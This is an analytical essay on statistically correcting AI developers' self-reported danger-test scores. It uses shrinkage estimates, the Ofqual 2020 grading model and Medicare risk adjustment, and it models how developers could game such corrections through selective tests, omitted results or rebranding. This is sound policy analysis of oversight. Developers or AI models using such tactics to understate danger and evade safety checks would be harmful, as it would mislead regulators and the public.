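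The method can't measure how generous grading is across all courses together. If grading were one point more generous in every course and every student were one point weaker, the grades would be identical. Vanderbei and his co-authors therefore assumed that inflatedness averages zero across all courses. For AI developers, the same assumption would mean that the industry as a whole reports accurately, but whether it does is what the regulator is trying to find out.

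The regulator also has no equivalent of the overlap between courses, because developers mostly report on their own models and little connects one developer's reports with another's. An outside tester can provide that connection by measuring every developer's models in the same way. The regulator can then see which developers overstate their models' safety more than others, even if the tester's scores are all somewhat too low. But to learn how much developers overstate safety in total, the regulator needs accurate scores, and outside scores on danger tests are only minimum estimates.

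### How much weight a short record deserves

Each verified result gives the regulator a gap, the number of points by which the report was too favourable. The standard shrinkage formula sets how far to trust a developer's average gap as an estimate of its lean:

correction = industry average + weight × (developer's average gap − industry average)

weight = between-developer variance / (between-developer variance + sampling variance)

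Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The between-developer variance measures how much developers' true leans differ. The sampling variance measures how much one developer's average gap would vary by luck. It equals the variance of a single gap divided by k, the number of checked reports, so it shrinks as the record grows. The regulator should rely mostly on a developer's record if developers differ a lot and the record is long, and treat the developer as an average one if developers are much alike or the record is short.

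In the opening example, the developer's gaps average 10 points and the industry's average 4. Suppose that developers' leans typically differ from the industry average by 3 points (a variance of 9), and that a single gap typically differs from the developer's lean by 6 points (a variance of 36). With two checked reports, the sampling variance is 36/2 = 18, so the weight is 9/(9 + 18), or one third. The correction is 4 + ⅓ × (10 − 4) = 6 points, the figure given earlier.

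The table shows what happens to the reported 48 as the record grows, if the average gap stays at 10. The last column assumes the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

| Checked reports | Weight on own record | Correction | Corrected score | Chance that an outside test finds 55 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 52.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 6.0 | 54.0 | 44% |
| 4 | 50% | 7.0 | 55.0 | 50% |
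| 10 | 71% | 8.3 | 56.3 | 58% |
| 20 | 83% | 9.0 | 57.0 | 63% |

At the fourth checked report, the model's corrected score crosses the trigger of 55 and the model needs stronger safeguards, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. The chance that it is really over the line changes more gradually, rising only from 44% with 2 checked reports to 63% with 20. A long record shows how much the developer usually inflates its reports, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the new report, which is still typically 6 points.

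Ofqual's errors partly cancelled out in the national results, but a regulator deciding about one model has no such average to fall back on.

### The formula applied to real gaps

The best published data for trying this are the eight gaps between developers' and Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond. These are capability scores, so the result is not direct evidence about danger scores.

The eight gaps average 0.66 points in the developers' favour. Epoch's standard errors imply a standard error of 0.96 for that average, so the true figure could plausibly be from −1.2 to 2.5. The variance of the gaps is 2.7. If all eight developers had the same inflation, chance alone would produce a variance of about 7.3 (the average of Epoch's squared standard errors).

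To estimate the between-developer variance, the regulator subtracts the second figure from the first and gets −4.6. A variance can't be negative, so the regulator sets the estimate to zero, which gives each developer's own record zero weight. Meta, with a gap of +2.8, and Mistral, with a gap of −2.7, would both get the industry's average correction of 0.66 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

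The gaps vary surprisingly little, though. Luck alone would produce a spread this small less than one time in ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests a reason. Some of the error in a score comes from which questions are on the test, and the rest from the model answering the same question differently each time. Epoch AI ran most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which averages out most of the second kind of error, so its standard errors mainly reflect luck with the questions. But the developers used the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores and leave the gap unchanged. The right sampling variance for a gap is therefore smaller than 7.3.

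How much smaller is unknown, because calculating it requires the developers' results for each question and the number of times they ran the test. It could matter a good deal. If the right figure were 1, the between-developer variance would be 1.7, and each developer's own gap would get 63% of the weight.

Dropping the Mistral score, which came from a third party, would also strengthen the evidence of a shared bias. The other seven gaps average 1.1 points, and given how much they vary, the true average probably lies between 0.2 and 2.1. This is weak evidence because it depends on dropping one row out of eight, but it suggests that developers may overstate their scores on this test by about a point.

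Epoch has only one gap for each developer, so the data would not justify a separate correction for each, even if the sampling variance were smaller. Meta's 2.8-point gap could reflect a lasting habit or a one-off difference in how Meta and Epoch set up the test, and only checking a second Meta report could show which.

Correcting a developer's later scores by a gap found in an earlier report can make them less accurate, as Anthropic's record shows. In October 2024 the company reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to test settings. A regulator that had then taken 10 points off Anthropic's later scores would have cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 74.9% to 64.9%, about 8 points below Epoch's result for that model.

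### When the noise is larger than it looks

Test settings affect scores more on long tasks than on multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the software that runs the model moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by up to 11 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The developer MiniMax found a 23-point difference on another test depending on which interface the tester used to reach its model. Danger tests for cyberattacks also use long tasks, so the gaps on them are probably much noisier than on GPQA, and a developer's past gaps deserve less weight.

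Published standard errors often leave out such differences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones. A regulator that used the published figures might give a developer's record a weight of 50% when the correct weight was only 14 to 26%.

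### What Ofqual's small-entry rule would do

Ofqual's rule for small entries would rule out any correction for an AI developer. It left teachers' grades alone when the harmonic mean of the current and past entries, n, was 5 or less. If reports take the place of students, a developer releasing one model has one current report and k past ones, which gives:

n = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/k) = 2k / (k + 1)

With one current report, n is 1 if the developer has one past report, 1.5 if it has three and 1.9 if it has twenty. As Ofqual pointed out, the harmonic mean can't exceed twice the current entry, so n stays below 2. Every developer with one current report would therefore keep its own assessment, however long and unflattering its record. The record would affect the result only when a developer reported on three models at once and had more than 15 checked past reports. For the record to replace the developer's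 assessment entirely, the developer would need at least eight current reports and, with eight, 120 past ones.

The smoother formula that Ofqual rejected would give the record a weight of n/(n + 6). That is 14% with one past report and 20% with three, and it never reaches 25%. If the record implied that the reported 48 should be 58, three past reports would raise it to 50.

Shrinkage gave a record of twenty reports a weight of 83%, while Ofqual's rule gives it no weight, because the two methods have different purposes. Shrinkage is meant to produce the estimate that is closest on average. Ofqual was predicting the spread of grades in a class, which luck affects more in smaller classes. Mike Cresswell also justified the lower limit of 5 with a stricter standard, that it must be possible to be 95% confident of bias. One report on one model can never meet that standard by itself.

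By Cresswell's reasoning, a developer's past record can pass this test with as few as six checked reports, if all of them erred in the developer's favour. The GPQA scores as a group don't pass. Six of the eight gaps favour the developer, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

### Counting tests instead of reports

A regulator might avoid the problem of small numbers by counting individual tests instead of reports. Suppose each system card contains 40 danger tests. A developer with one current and one past report would then have an n of 40, far above Ofqual's upper limit of 15. The weight on its past record would rise from zero to 100% only because the regulator changed what it counts.

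However, the 40 tests are not independent, because the same team ran them, probably with the same software and under the same deadline. If the team gave the model too little time to work, most of the scores will be too low. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test called DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the links between questions about the same passage made the standard error three times larger, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions.

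Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent tests that m related tests are worth:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of two tests in the same report, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they always occur together.

| ρ | What 40 tests are worth | Upper limit, however many tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | none |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 20 |
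| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the tests had a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand of them would provide less information than five independent ones. With one current report and three past ones, n would then be 6.8, and Ofqual's rule would give the record a weight of 18%.

Nobody appears to have measured ρ for danger tests. To estimate it, an outside tester would have to repeat many tests from the same report and see whether the gaps were similar. If they were, the regulator would have good evidence about that report but not much about the developer's next one, which a different team might prepare with better tools. The regulator would therefore still need results from other reports, however many tests were repeated from the first.

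### Models and tests that keep changing

The statistical model so far assumes that a developer's tendency to inflate its results stays the same. This is roughly true of most schools, but AI developers change their models, staff and test software between reports, and replace tests that have become too easy.

The best models are close to the maximum score on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can't overstate a true score of 96.3% by more than 3.7 points, so a regulator couldn't apply a 10-point inflation estimate from when models scored 60%. When a harder test replaces this one, the regulator will start with no verified results on it.

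A long record is also less useful if the lean drifts. Suppose that a developer's lean typically shifts by 5 points from one model to the next, and that individual gaps still vary around it by 6. The best estimate then puts 56% of the weight on the latest checked report, 25% on the one before and 11% on the one before that, so older reports hardly count. Even with a very long record, the next gap will typically differ from the estimate by 9 points, compared with about 6 if the lean had stayed constant. That error is almost as large as the 10-point lean the regulator wants to remove.

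Scoring methods are another source of drift. In many safety tests, a second AI model, the grader, classifies each answer as harmful or not. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one grader twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had it grade six models' answers to 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. If a regulator set a limit of 25%, the model would pass with six of the twelve versions and fail with the rest.

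The regulator couldn't remove this effect with a fixed conversion between versions, because the same changes of wording moved GPT-4.1's result by only 2.1 points. Copyright requests caused most of the disagreement, with a range of 39.6 points. The ranges for the most serious subjects, chemical and biological requests and cybercrime, were only about 4 points.

Different tests vary even more in what they count as unsafe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tried every combination of questions and scoring methods from five safety tests on 13 models. On one set of questions, the test's own method rated 97% of answers unsafe. Among the other methods, the one with the strictest definition of harmful detail rated only 12% of the same answers unsafe. If a developer used one of these two methods and an outside tester used the other, a regulator would find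 a large gap between their scores even if neither had made a mistake. Verified results are useful for a correction only if the outside tester scores answers the same way as the developer.

### Outcomes too rare to learn from

Ofqual could test its model on past exam results. An AI regulator most wants to predict catastrophes, and it can't wait for enough of them to happen before checking developers' forecasts.

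Suppose developers put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for each new model. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in 50 models would be 95% if they were right, and 61% if the true risk were 1 in 100. A clean record of that length is therefore only weak evidence that the developers' estimate is right.

In practice, the verified results would have to be repeated tests. These can show that a developer's reported 48 should have been 58, but not whether 55 was the right trigger or how much more likely harm becomes at 58.

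The estimate also depends on which models outside testers re-test. They tend to choose models that seem important or suspicious, and they often rely on developers for access. If they mostly check suspicious reports, the average gap between the developer's results and theirs will overstate the inflation in the unchecked reports. If developers give access mainly when they are confident of the result, the average gap will understate it. A regulator could avoid both problems by choosing at random which reports to check.

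### Whether comparisons are more reliable

Ofqual kept the rankings and discarded the absolute judgements. Doing the same for AI has some appeal, because a bias that affects all of a developer's models equally doesn't change their order.

Comparisons are also more precise when made question by question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If a tester compares only total scores, two models typically must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing their results on each question, and averaging over repeated attempts, reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

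Rankings also stay mostly the same under some changes that alter the scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording the questions changed models' scores but largely preserved their order. In Zhang's experiment, switching between versions of the grader's instructions changed the order of fewer than one in fifteen pairs of models on average.

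Most of the pairs that changed places were models of middling safety. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest of their 13 models, but a model adapted for finance moved nine places depending on the questions and scoring method. Rankings are therefore reliable mainly for models that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and those are the models a regulator needs the least help with.

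A model's ranking on one risk is also a poor guide to its ranking on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how twelve models ranked on four tests, which covered misuse, hijacking by hidden instructions and breaking rules to reach a goal. Agreement between the tests was 0.10, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar problem outside safety. Models typically moved six or seven places in the rankings between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests should predict.

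The larger difficulty is turning a ranking into a decision. Ofqual could do this because it knew roughly how many students nationally should get each grade, but nobody knows how many of this year's AI models should count as dangerous, which could be all of them or none.

A regulator could also use comparisons by having the developer test its new model alongside an older one that outsiders have already measured on the same test. Suppose the developer gets 48 for the new model and 35 for the old one, and outsiders found 45 for the old one. The regulator would add the developer's 13-point difference to the outsiders' 45 and estimate 58 for the new model. This method needs only one verified result, and the developer's bias cancels out if it affects both models equally. When a test changes, outsiders can run the new version on the old model before the new model is ready.

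This estimate contains the noise from both of the developer's scores, so with the earlier figures it would typically be off by about 8.5 points, or less if using the same questions cancels some of the noise. That is slightly better than the 9-point error from a long record with a drifting lean. The method fails if the developer's engineers have had a year to learn how to get the best out of the old model but only a few weeks with the new one. Their tests would then understate the new model's abilities by more than they understated the old model's, and even the corrected 58 would be too low.

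## How developers would respond to a known correction

Shrinkage treats a developer's bias as a habit for the regulator to estimate. But developers partly choose how much to inflate their reports, and they may choose differently if they know how the regulator will correct them. In the simplest economic model of the situation, however, developers exaggerate just as much as before, even though the regulator removes the exaggeration.

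### Why an expected deduction leaves inflation in place

Suppose a developer can make its model look a points safer than it is, which on a danger test means reporting a score a points too low. Each point is worth v to the developer, in shorter delays and cheaper safeguards. Inflation also costs it ca²/2, for the work of arranging favourable tests and the risk of exposure, and this cost rises faster as the exaggeration grows. The regulator deducts a fixed number of points, D, from the safety that every developer claims, by adding D to its danger score. The developer's payoff is:

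v(a − D) − ca²/2

The deduction lowers the developer's payoff by vD whatever the developer reports, so D does not affect the best amount of inflation, a. One more point of inflation adds v to the payoff and subtracts about ca, so the developer stops where the two are equal, at a = v/c.

If v is 4 and c is 1, every developer inflates by 4 points. A regulator that has learned this deducts 4, and its corrected scores are right on average. The table shows the developer's payoff in each case.

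| | Regulator deducts nothing | Regulator deducts 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports honestly | 0 | −16 |
| Developer inflates by 4 | +8 | −8 |

A developer is 8 better off inflating its report, whether or not the regulator makes a deduction. Developers would all prefer honest reports with no deduction to inflated reports with one, which misleads no one and leaves each of them 8 worse off. But if the regulator stopped deducting, they would keep inflating their reports and get credit for it.

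An honest developer does worst under a known correction. Suppose two developers' models both have a true danger score of 52, and a score of 55 triggers stronger safeguards. One developer inflates its model's safety by reporting 48, which the regulator corrects to 52. The other reports 52, which the regulator corrects to 56, so it has to pay for safeguards that its competitor avoids with an equally dangerous model. The 4 points added to its score are v/c, the amount by which everyone else inflates. The honest developer can't avoid the correction by saying that it is honest, because the others would say the same.

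In the model, every point is worth the same to a developer. In practice, a developer gains most from points that bring a score under a trigger, so inflation would probably be largest for AI systems scoring just over 55.

### The economics behind the model

The economist Bengt Holmström developed this reasoning for managers whose employers judge their talent by their output. A manager can look more talented by working harder. Employers expect this and allow for it, so the extra work doesn't raise their opinion of the manager, but a manager who stopped would look less able than they are. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's model of these "career concerns" and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same. The manager's extra effort does give the employer some useful work, whereas a developer who inflates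 a safety self-assessment produces nothing of value by doing so.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied similar reasoning to company profits. Managers who care about today's share price can raise current profits by cutting spending that would have paid off later, such as extra attention to clients, which outsiders can't easily tell from ordinary costs. Investors expect this and discount the profits correctly, but the managers are still "trapped". Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

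In Stein's model, managers inflate more when investors rely more on current profits to predict later ones. A regulator could therefore reduce inflation by relying less on a developer's report. If it gave the report half the weight and took the rest from independent evidence, the developer would inflate by 2 points instead of 4, because each point would gain it only v/2. If the report had no weight, the developer would have no reason to inflate. Ofqual's model gave no weight to teachers' grades in large classes. But a regulator that ignores the report also loses whatever the developer knows about its new AI model, and the developer has little reason to run its tests well if the regulator won't use the results.

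Making inflation more costly also reduces it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who can exaggerate to a receiver but bears a cost for doing so. Almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver allows for it, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than they are. Senders exaggerate less as lying becomes more costly, for example because of random audits with penalties. In the simple model, doubling c halves the inflation to 2 points. But the penalties would have to cover ordinary under-elicitation, and the good-faith exemptions in California and New York probably prevent that.

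Kartik's model also has an upper limit on what a sender can claim, and senders with good news cluster near it, so the receiver can't tell them apart. This would do little harm on a 100-point danger scale, where only the safest AI models would cluster near zero. It would do more harm if developers reported only a category, such as "below the threshold". AI models with true scores of 20 and 58 could then get the same report, and no deduction could separate them.

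The assumption that honest reporting takes no extra effort is the least suited to AI. Thorough testing takes staff, time and computing power, so the report that takes the least effort is probably one that understates the danger. If a developer that made no special effort in either direction would report a score 3 points too low, its actual report would be 3 + 4 = 7 points too low.

### Making past gaps count

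The incentive changes if inflation this year leads to a larger deduction next year. Suppose an outside tester measures the gap in each report, and the regulator sets a developer's next deduction by giving weight w to its latest gap and the rest to the industry average. A point of inflation still gains the developer v now, but it costs wv a year later. Companies value money next year less than money today, so the model multiplies that cost by a discount factor, d. The developer now chooses:

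a = v(1 − dw)/c

With v/c = 4, w = 0.5 and d = 0.9, inflation falls from 4 points to 2.2. An honest developer also does better, because the regulator deducts 2.2 points in the developer's first year, when it has no record, and 1.1 in later years. The deduction never reaches zero because half of it still reflects what other companies do.

Basing the deduction on more years of past gaps deters inflation more. Suppose the regulator instead sets each deduction halfway between the previous one and the latest gap. After discounting, a developer then loses 0.45 points next year for each point of inflation, 0.20 the year after and smaller amounts after that, for a total of 0.82. Inflation drops to about 0.7 points, and an honest developer's deduction halves every year. But the effects of chance errors also last for years. If luck typically moves a single gap by 6 points, it will move the next deduction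 by 3, and a developer that had done nothing wrong could keep losing points for years.

The best weight for deterring inflation may also differ from the best weight for estimating it. With the figures used earlier for shrinkage, a developer's first checked report determines 20% of its next correction, but its twenty-first determines only 4%. As the regulator becomes surer of a developer's lean, each new gap changes the correction less, and the developer can inflate more freely. Holmström found the same pattern in careers, where managers work hardest when they are young and employers know least about them. A lean that drifts from year to year is harder to estimate, but the regulator then has to rely on recent reports, which gives the developer a reason to keep them accurate.

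This works only if someone independent measures the gaps. If the regulator checked one report in four, chosen at random, the expected weight on this year's gap would fall to 0.125 and inflation would rise to about 3.6 points. If it checked none, inflation would return to 4 points. Asking the developer to re-test its own model wouldn't help, because the developer could inflate both results. The developer could also shrink the measured gap by giving the outside tester less time or poorer access, so the regulator must also control the tester's time and access.

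With proper checks, the correction could improve honest work as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the weakness of developers' internal evaluations to their incentives and to the limits of what they can foresee about their own systems. A deduction cannot make engineers foresee more, but it can give them a reason to look for the formatting error or missing tool that made a danger score too low, because an outside tester may find it and their next model would then receive a larger deduction.

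### Ways round the correction

A developer can keep the gap between its own results and an outside tester's small by inflating its assessment in ways the regulator doesn't measure. The easiest way is to choose favorable tests, as with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, because an outside tester who repeats correctly reported tests will find no gap. A correction that punishes gaps makes this selection more attractive, unless the regulator decides which tests count.

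The developer can also leave out bad results. Economists' standard remedy is to assume the worst about anything missing. In the models Kartik describes where people can stay silent but not lie, all the information comes out, because anyone with better news than the receiver assumes has a reason to reveal it. Companies don't always reveal good results, as Z.ai's omission of one showed, so a regulator that assumed the worst would sometimes be wrong. That may be acceptable, since the company could correct the mistake by publishing the result.

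A developer could also build up a good record on models where little is at stake. Under the earlier shrinkage figures, a developer with no record gets the industry's average correction of 4 points, and ten accurate reports on small, harmless models would reduce this to 1.1. If the developer then reported 52 for a flagship model with a true score of 58, the regulator would correct the score to 53.1 and let the model through. Without the ten reports, the corrected score would be 56. The regulator could restrict the record to gaps from models with similar stakes, but there would be few of these.

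A developer with a bad record could start again under another name. In the earlier example, a developer with twenty checked reports got a 9-point correction, which raised its reported 48 to 57. A new company reporting the same 48 would get the average correction and score 52, under the trigger. In 2020, exam boards used a national register to trace schools that had merged or changed their names and connect them to their old results, according to Ofqual's guidance, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level*. AI developers would be harder to trace, because a school keeps its buildings and most of its pupils, while an AI team can leave for a new company and take its testing habits along. The regulator could remove the advantage of starting again by giving all newcomers a 9-point correction, but this would penalize honest newcomers for other companies' records.

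Some rules would discourage good safety work. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after it had done well, so managers held back output to keep future targets low. Economists call this the ratchet effect. If a regulator would respond to a danger score of 30 by expecting 30 from every later model, a developer whose safeguards could bring the score down to 30 would have reason to stop at 54. Likewise, a company that spent three months on an unusually thorough test might fear that the regulator would demand three months every time. A deduction based on the gap between report and check depends on how accurate the report was, not on how good the result was, so it avoids the first problem but not the second.

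### What schools did when they expected a correction

Schools in 2020 knew that a correction was coming but did not know the full method. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 arrangements* told them that exam boards would standardise all grades and that every school was "highly likely" to see an adjustment in at least one subject.

*Centre Judgements* (Holmes, Churchward and colleagues, 2021) reported Ofqual's interviews with school staff, held before the A-level results came out. Many schools had tried to guess how the correction would work. One head followed an unofficial coursework rule of aiming about 5% high, but not so high that "the exam board will bring you down". A deputy head described a tolerance of 5 to 7%. Other schools matched their past results almost exactly, hoping to avoid any adjustment, and a few hesitated to submit top grades.

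The prospect of a correction seems to have pushed some teachers toward higher grades and others toward lower ones. One head of department had wondered, "should I inflate mine", since other schools would do so and everyone's grades would then come down. Another was sure they would have graded higher without moderation. The interviewees were drawn from survey respondents, so their accounts can't show which reaction was more common.

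The schools' restraint fits the economic model only because they expected a larger correction if they inflated grades a lot. They were mistaken about big classes, where teachers' grades didn't count. One deputy head suggested a motive that is missing from the model. A school that submitted an A* could blame Ofqual if the grade was lowered, and stay on good terms with the student. Similarly, an AI developer could tell its customers that its own tests had shown the product was safe, and blame the regulator for the delay.

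Schools also had no future rounds to worry about. With the exams cancelled, nobody could measure how far each school's grades were off, and the Department for Education had promised not to hold schools to account for that summer's results, according to April guidance titled *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA in maths* (2020). In the model's terms, w was zero. AI developers release models repeatedly, so a regulator could make their past gaps count. It would also have to persuade them that the correction would last. Schools that had graded generously benefited when Ofqual withdrew its grades, and a developer that expects the regulator to withdraw its correction has an extra reason to inflate its self-assessment.

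### Whether to publish the method

Ofqual withheld details of its model while schools were grading because, according to its guidance, publishing them "could have influenced how centres approached this task". The concern was reasonable, since a school with very few students in a subject would have learned that, under the rule for small entries, the exam boards would accept whatever it submitted. A developer could exploit a published formula more precisely. If it knows that the regulator will add 7 points and that the trigger is 55, it needs to report less than 48, and it can repeat a test until the score is 47.

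Joe Tomlinson of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued for disclosure in Tes' *Ofqual ‘has legal duty’ to reveal grading model details* (2020). He accepted that the risk of people getting round a model can be a good reason for reluctance to disclose it. But courts have repeatedly found a strong presumption in favour of disclosure, because people need to know how a public body makes decisions about them if they are to understand and challenge those decisions. Without the details, outsiders could not tell whether the model was unfair to strong students at weak schools. Tes later reported that Ofqual's board had decided in May to consult the exam boards, but not the public, on the final details.

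For AI, another reason to publish the formula is that a correction based on past gaps discourages inflation only if developers know about it. If a developer doesn't know that this year's gap will raise next year's deduction, it will act as if w were zero and inflate by the full 4 points. A secret formula might still give the regulator better estimates, but developers would not report more honestly.

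The correction would also be hard to keep secret. Ofqual had to protect its method for a single round of grading. An AI developer would submit reports year after year and see which of its models the regulator held back. From those decisions it could gradually work out the correction. Large companies with many models and good statisticians would manage this sooner than small ones.

A regulator could publish the formula, the weights and the rules for newcomers, but keep secret which reports it will check and which questions the outside testers will ask. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that misreports only when it expects no audit. The audits found no gap when the firm knew their dates, but did find one when the dates were random and private. But a developer that wants to dispute a gap needs to see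 the questions its model answered, and it can then prepare its next model for them. The testers would then need new questions, and would have to show that these were as hard as the old ones before comparing one year's gap with the next.

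## Regulators that already discount what firms and officials report

In the simplest economic model, every firm exaggerates by the same amount, the regulator deducts that amount, and firms keep exaggerating. The United States has paid private health insurers in roughly this way since 2010. Bank supervisors and the UK Treasury use corrections that depend more on the record or evidence behind each report. All three systems have lasted for years despite objections, although a US court struck down a related rule for recovering money from insurers.

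### How Medicare corrects insurers' diagnoses

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, while in Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member. More than half of those eligible have chosen a private plan, and the government will pay the insurers about $615 billion in 2026, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments.

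The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays insurers more for sicker people so that insurers have no reason to avoid them. It multiplies a base payment by a risk score, which rises with the diagnoses the insurer reports. If the base payment is $1,000 a month, the insurer receives $1,200 a month for a person with a score of 1.2. Insurers therefore benefit from making their members look sicker, and AI developers have a similar incentive to make their models look weak.

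Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every condition, so the same person tends to get a higher risk score with a private insurer. The causes range from more thorough record-keeping to fraud, and MedPAC says the available data often cannot separate them. CMS doesn't try to separate them and instead lowers every insurer's risk scores by the same percentage. This makes scores comparable between traditional Medicare and private plans without accusing any insurer of lying. The cut began at 3.41% in 2010. The law now sets a minimum of 5.9%, and CMS has never gone above the minimum, although the law allows it to.

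To measure the inflation, MedPAC compares insurers' risk scores with those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It estimates that insurers' scores were about 14% too high in 2024 and projects about 10% for 2026. With a 10% excess, the cut leaves:

1.10 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.035

MedPAC puts the remainder at about 4%, or $22 billion in 2026. It estimates that another $57 billion of extra spending arises because people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. The cut does not address that problem, which would exist even if every diagnosis were recorded the same way.

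A uniform cut treats insurers very differently if their habits differ. The invented insurers below have equally healthy members.

| Insurer | Excess in risk scores | Payment error after the 5.9% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3% | 3.1% too low |
| Average | 10% | 3.5% too high |
| Aggressive | 25% | 17.6% too high |

Actual excesses also vary widely. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers had average excesses of more than 20%. MedPAC notes that insurers with higher scores can afford more extra benefits and so attract more members. A cautious insurer loses money on each member and may also lose members.

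Ofqual rejected a flat deduction in 2020 for the same reason.

### Why the 5.9% has lasted

The size of the inflation is disputed. In a memo issued on the day of MedPAC's report, Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, cited an analysis by CMS leaders that put the excess at only 1.5–2%. Buck works for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, but the analysis came from the people who run the programme. If their figure is what remains after the cut, it is about half of MedPAC's 4%. If it is the whole excess before the cut, the 5.9% cut is already too large.

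MedPAC first estimated the excess for 2025 at 16.4%, then lowered it to 12.5% when newer data arrived, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over*. That revision was about as large as the overpayment MedPAC thinks remains in 2026. Even with about 35 million members to compare, a regulator can be unsure how much inflation remains, because it has to decide which people in traditional Medicare are similar to them.

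The 5.9% cut has lasted partly because it doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Congress set it as the legal minimum, so CMS doesn't have to defend a new calculation each year. The disadvantage is that the cut stayed the same while MedPAC's estimate of the excess fell from 14% to 10%.

Between 2024 and 2026, CMS also reduced the excess by phasing in a new risk model, V28, which changed how diagnoses translate into payment. MedPAC estimates that each year of the phase-in cut the excess by 2.9 percentage points. Two more such cuts would have lowered it from 14% in 2024 to about 8% in 2026. The projection for 2026 is 10%, which implies that other factors kept pushing insurers' scores up.

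Insurers can respond before CMS settles each year's payments. The agency publishes its plans at least 60 days before the final rates and allows at least 30 days for comment, according to CMS's *2027 Advance Notice*. For 2027 it proposed nearly flat payments and another new risk model, and received nearly 47,000 comments, a record. The objections included thousands of identical letters, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*. CMS then dropped the new model and raised payments by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion, but kept the 5.9% cut, as the trade publication Becker's reported in *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*.

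CMS also kept a narrower correction, under which it will ignore most diagnoses that insurers find by searching old medical records, unless they are linked to a visit or treatment. KFF reports that this is expected to reduce average payments by 1.5%. Because the correction changes which evidence counts, insurers that relied heavily on such searches will lose more than others.

### The fight over auditing insurers

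CMS also audits individual insurers by checking whether the medical records of a sample of members support the diagnoses reported for them. These audits address invented diagnoses, but an insurer that records every genuine condition will pass, and its members will still have higher scores than they would in traditional Medicare. The uniform cut addresses that difference. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that federal auditors had found almost $180 million of overpayments to two plans over two years.

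The main dispute has been about extrapolation, which means applying the error rate in a sample to everyone in the plan. Suppose auditors check 200 of a plan's 50,000 members and find an average overpayment of $300 per member. CMS would recover $60,000 if it collected only the overpayments in the sample, and $15 million if it extrapolated.

CMS announced in 2010 that it would extrapolate. Insurers objected that the payment rates came from traditional Medicare's records, which also contain unsupported diagnoses. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare report a condition for 100 patients, but only 90 have it, and those 90 cost an extra $1,000 each. The extra cost is $90,000, or $900 per reported diagnosis, so CMS pays insurers $900 for each diagnosis they report. An insurer with the same error rate also reports 100 cases and receives $90,000, which equals the extra cost of its 90 real cases.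 If auditors then take back $900 for each of the ten unsupported diagnoses, the insurer has $81,000 to pay for $90,000 of care.

In 2012 CMS accepted the point and adopted an offset, called the fee-for-service adjuster, to allow for errors in traditional Medicare. In 2018 it proposed dropping the offset, and in 2023 it did so in a final rule that applied to payments back to 2018. Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued.

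A federal judge in the Northern District of Texas struck the rule down on 25 September 2025 in *Humana Inc. v. Becerra*, finding that CMS had changed its reasons without fair notice. The 2018 proposal had relied on a study of payment errors and on fairness between audited and unaudited plans. The final rule relied instead on a new reading of the law, which insurers had had no proper chance to answer. The judge also gave weight to the "enormous unforeseen costs" that insurers might face after years of operating under the old policy.

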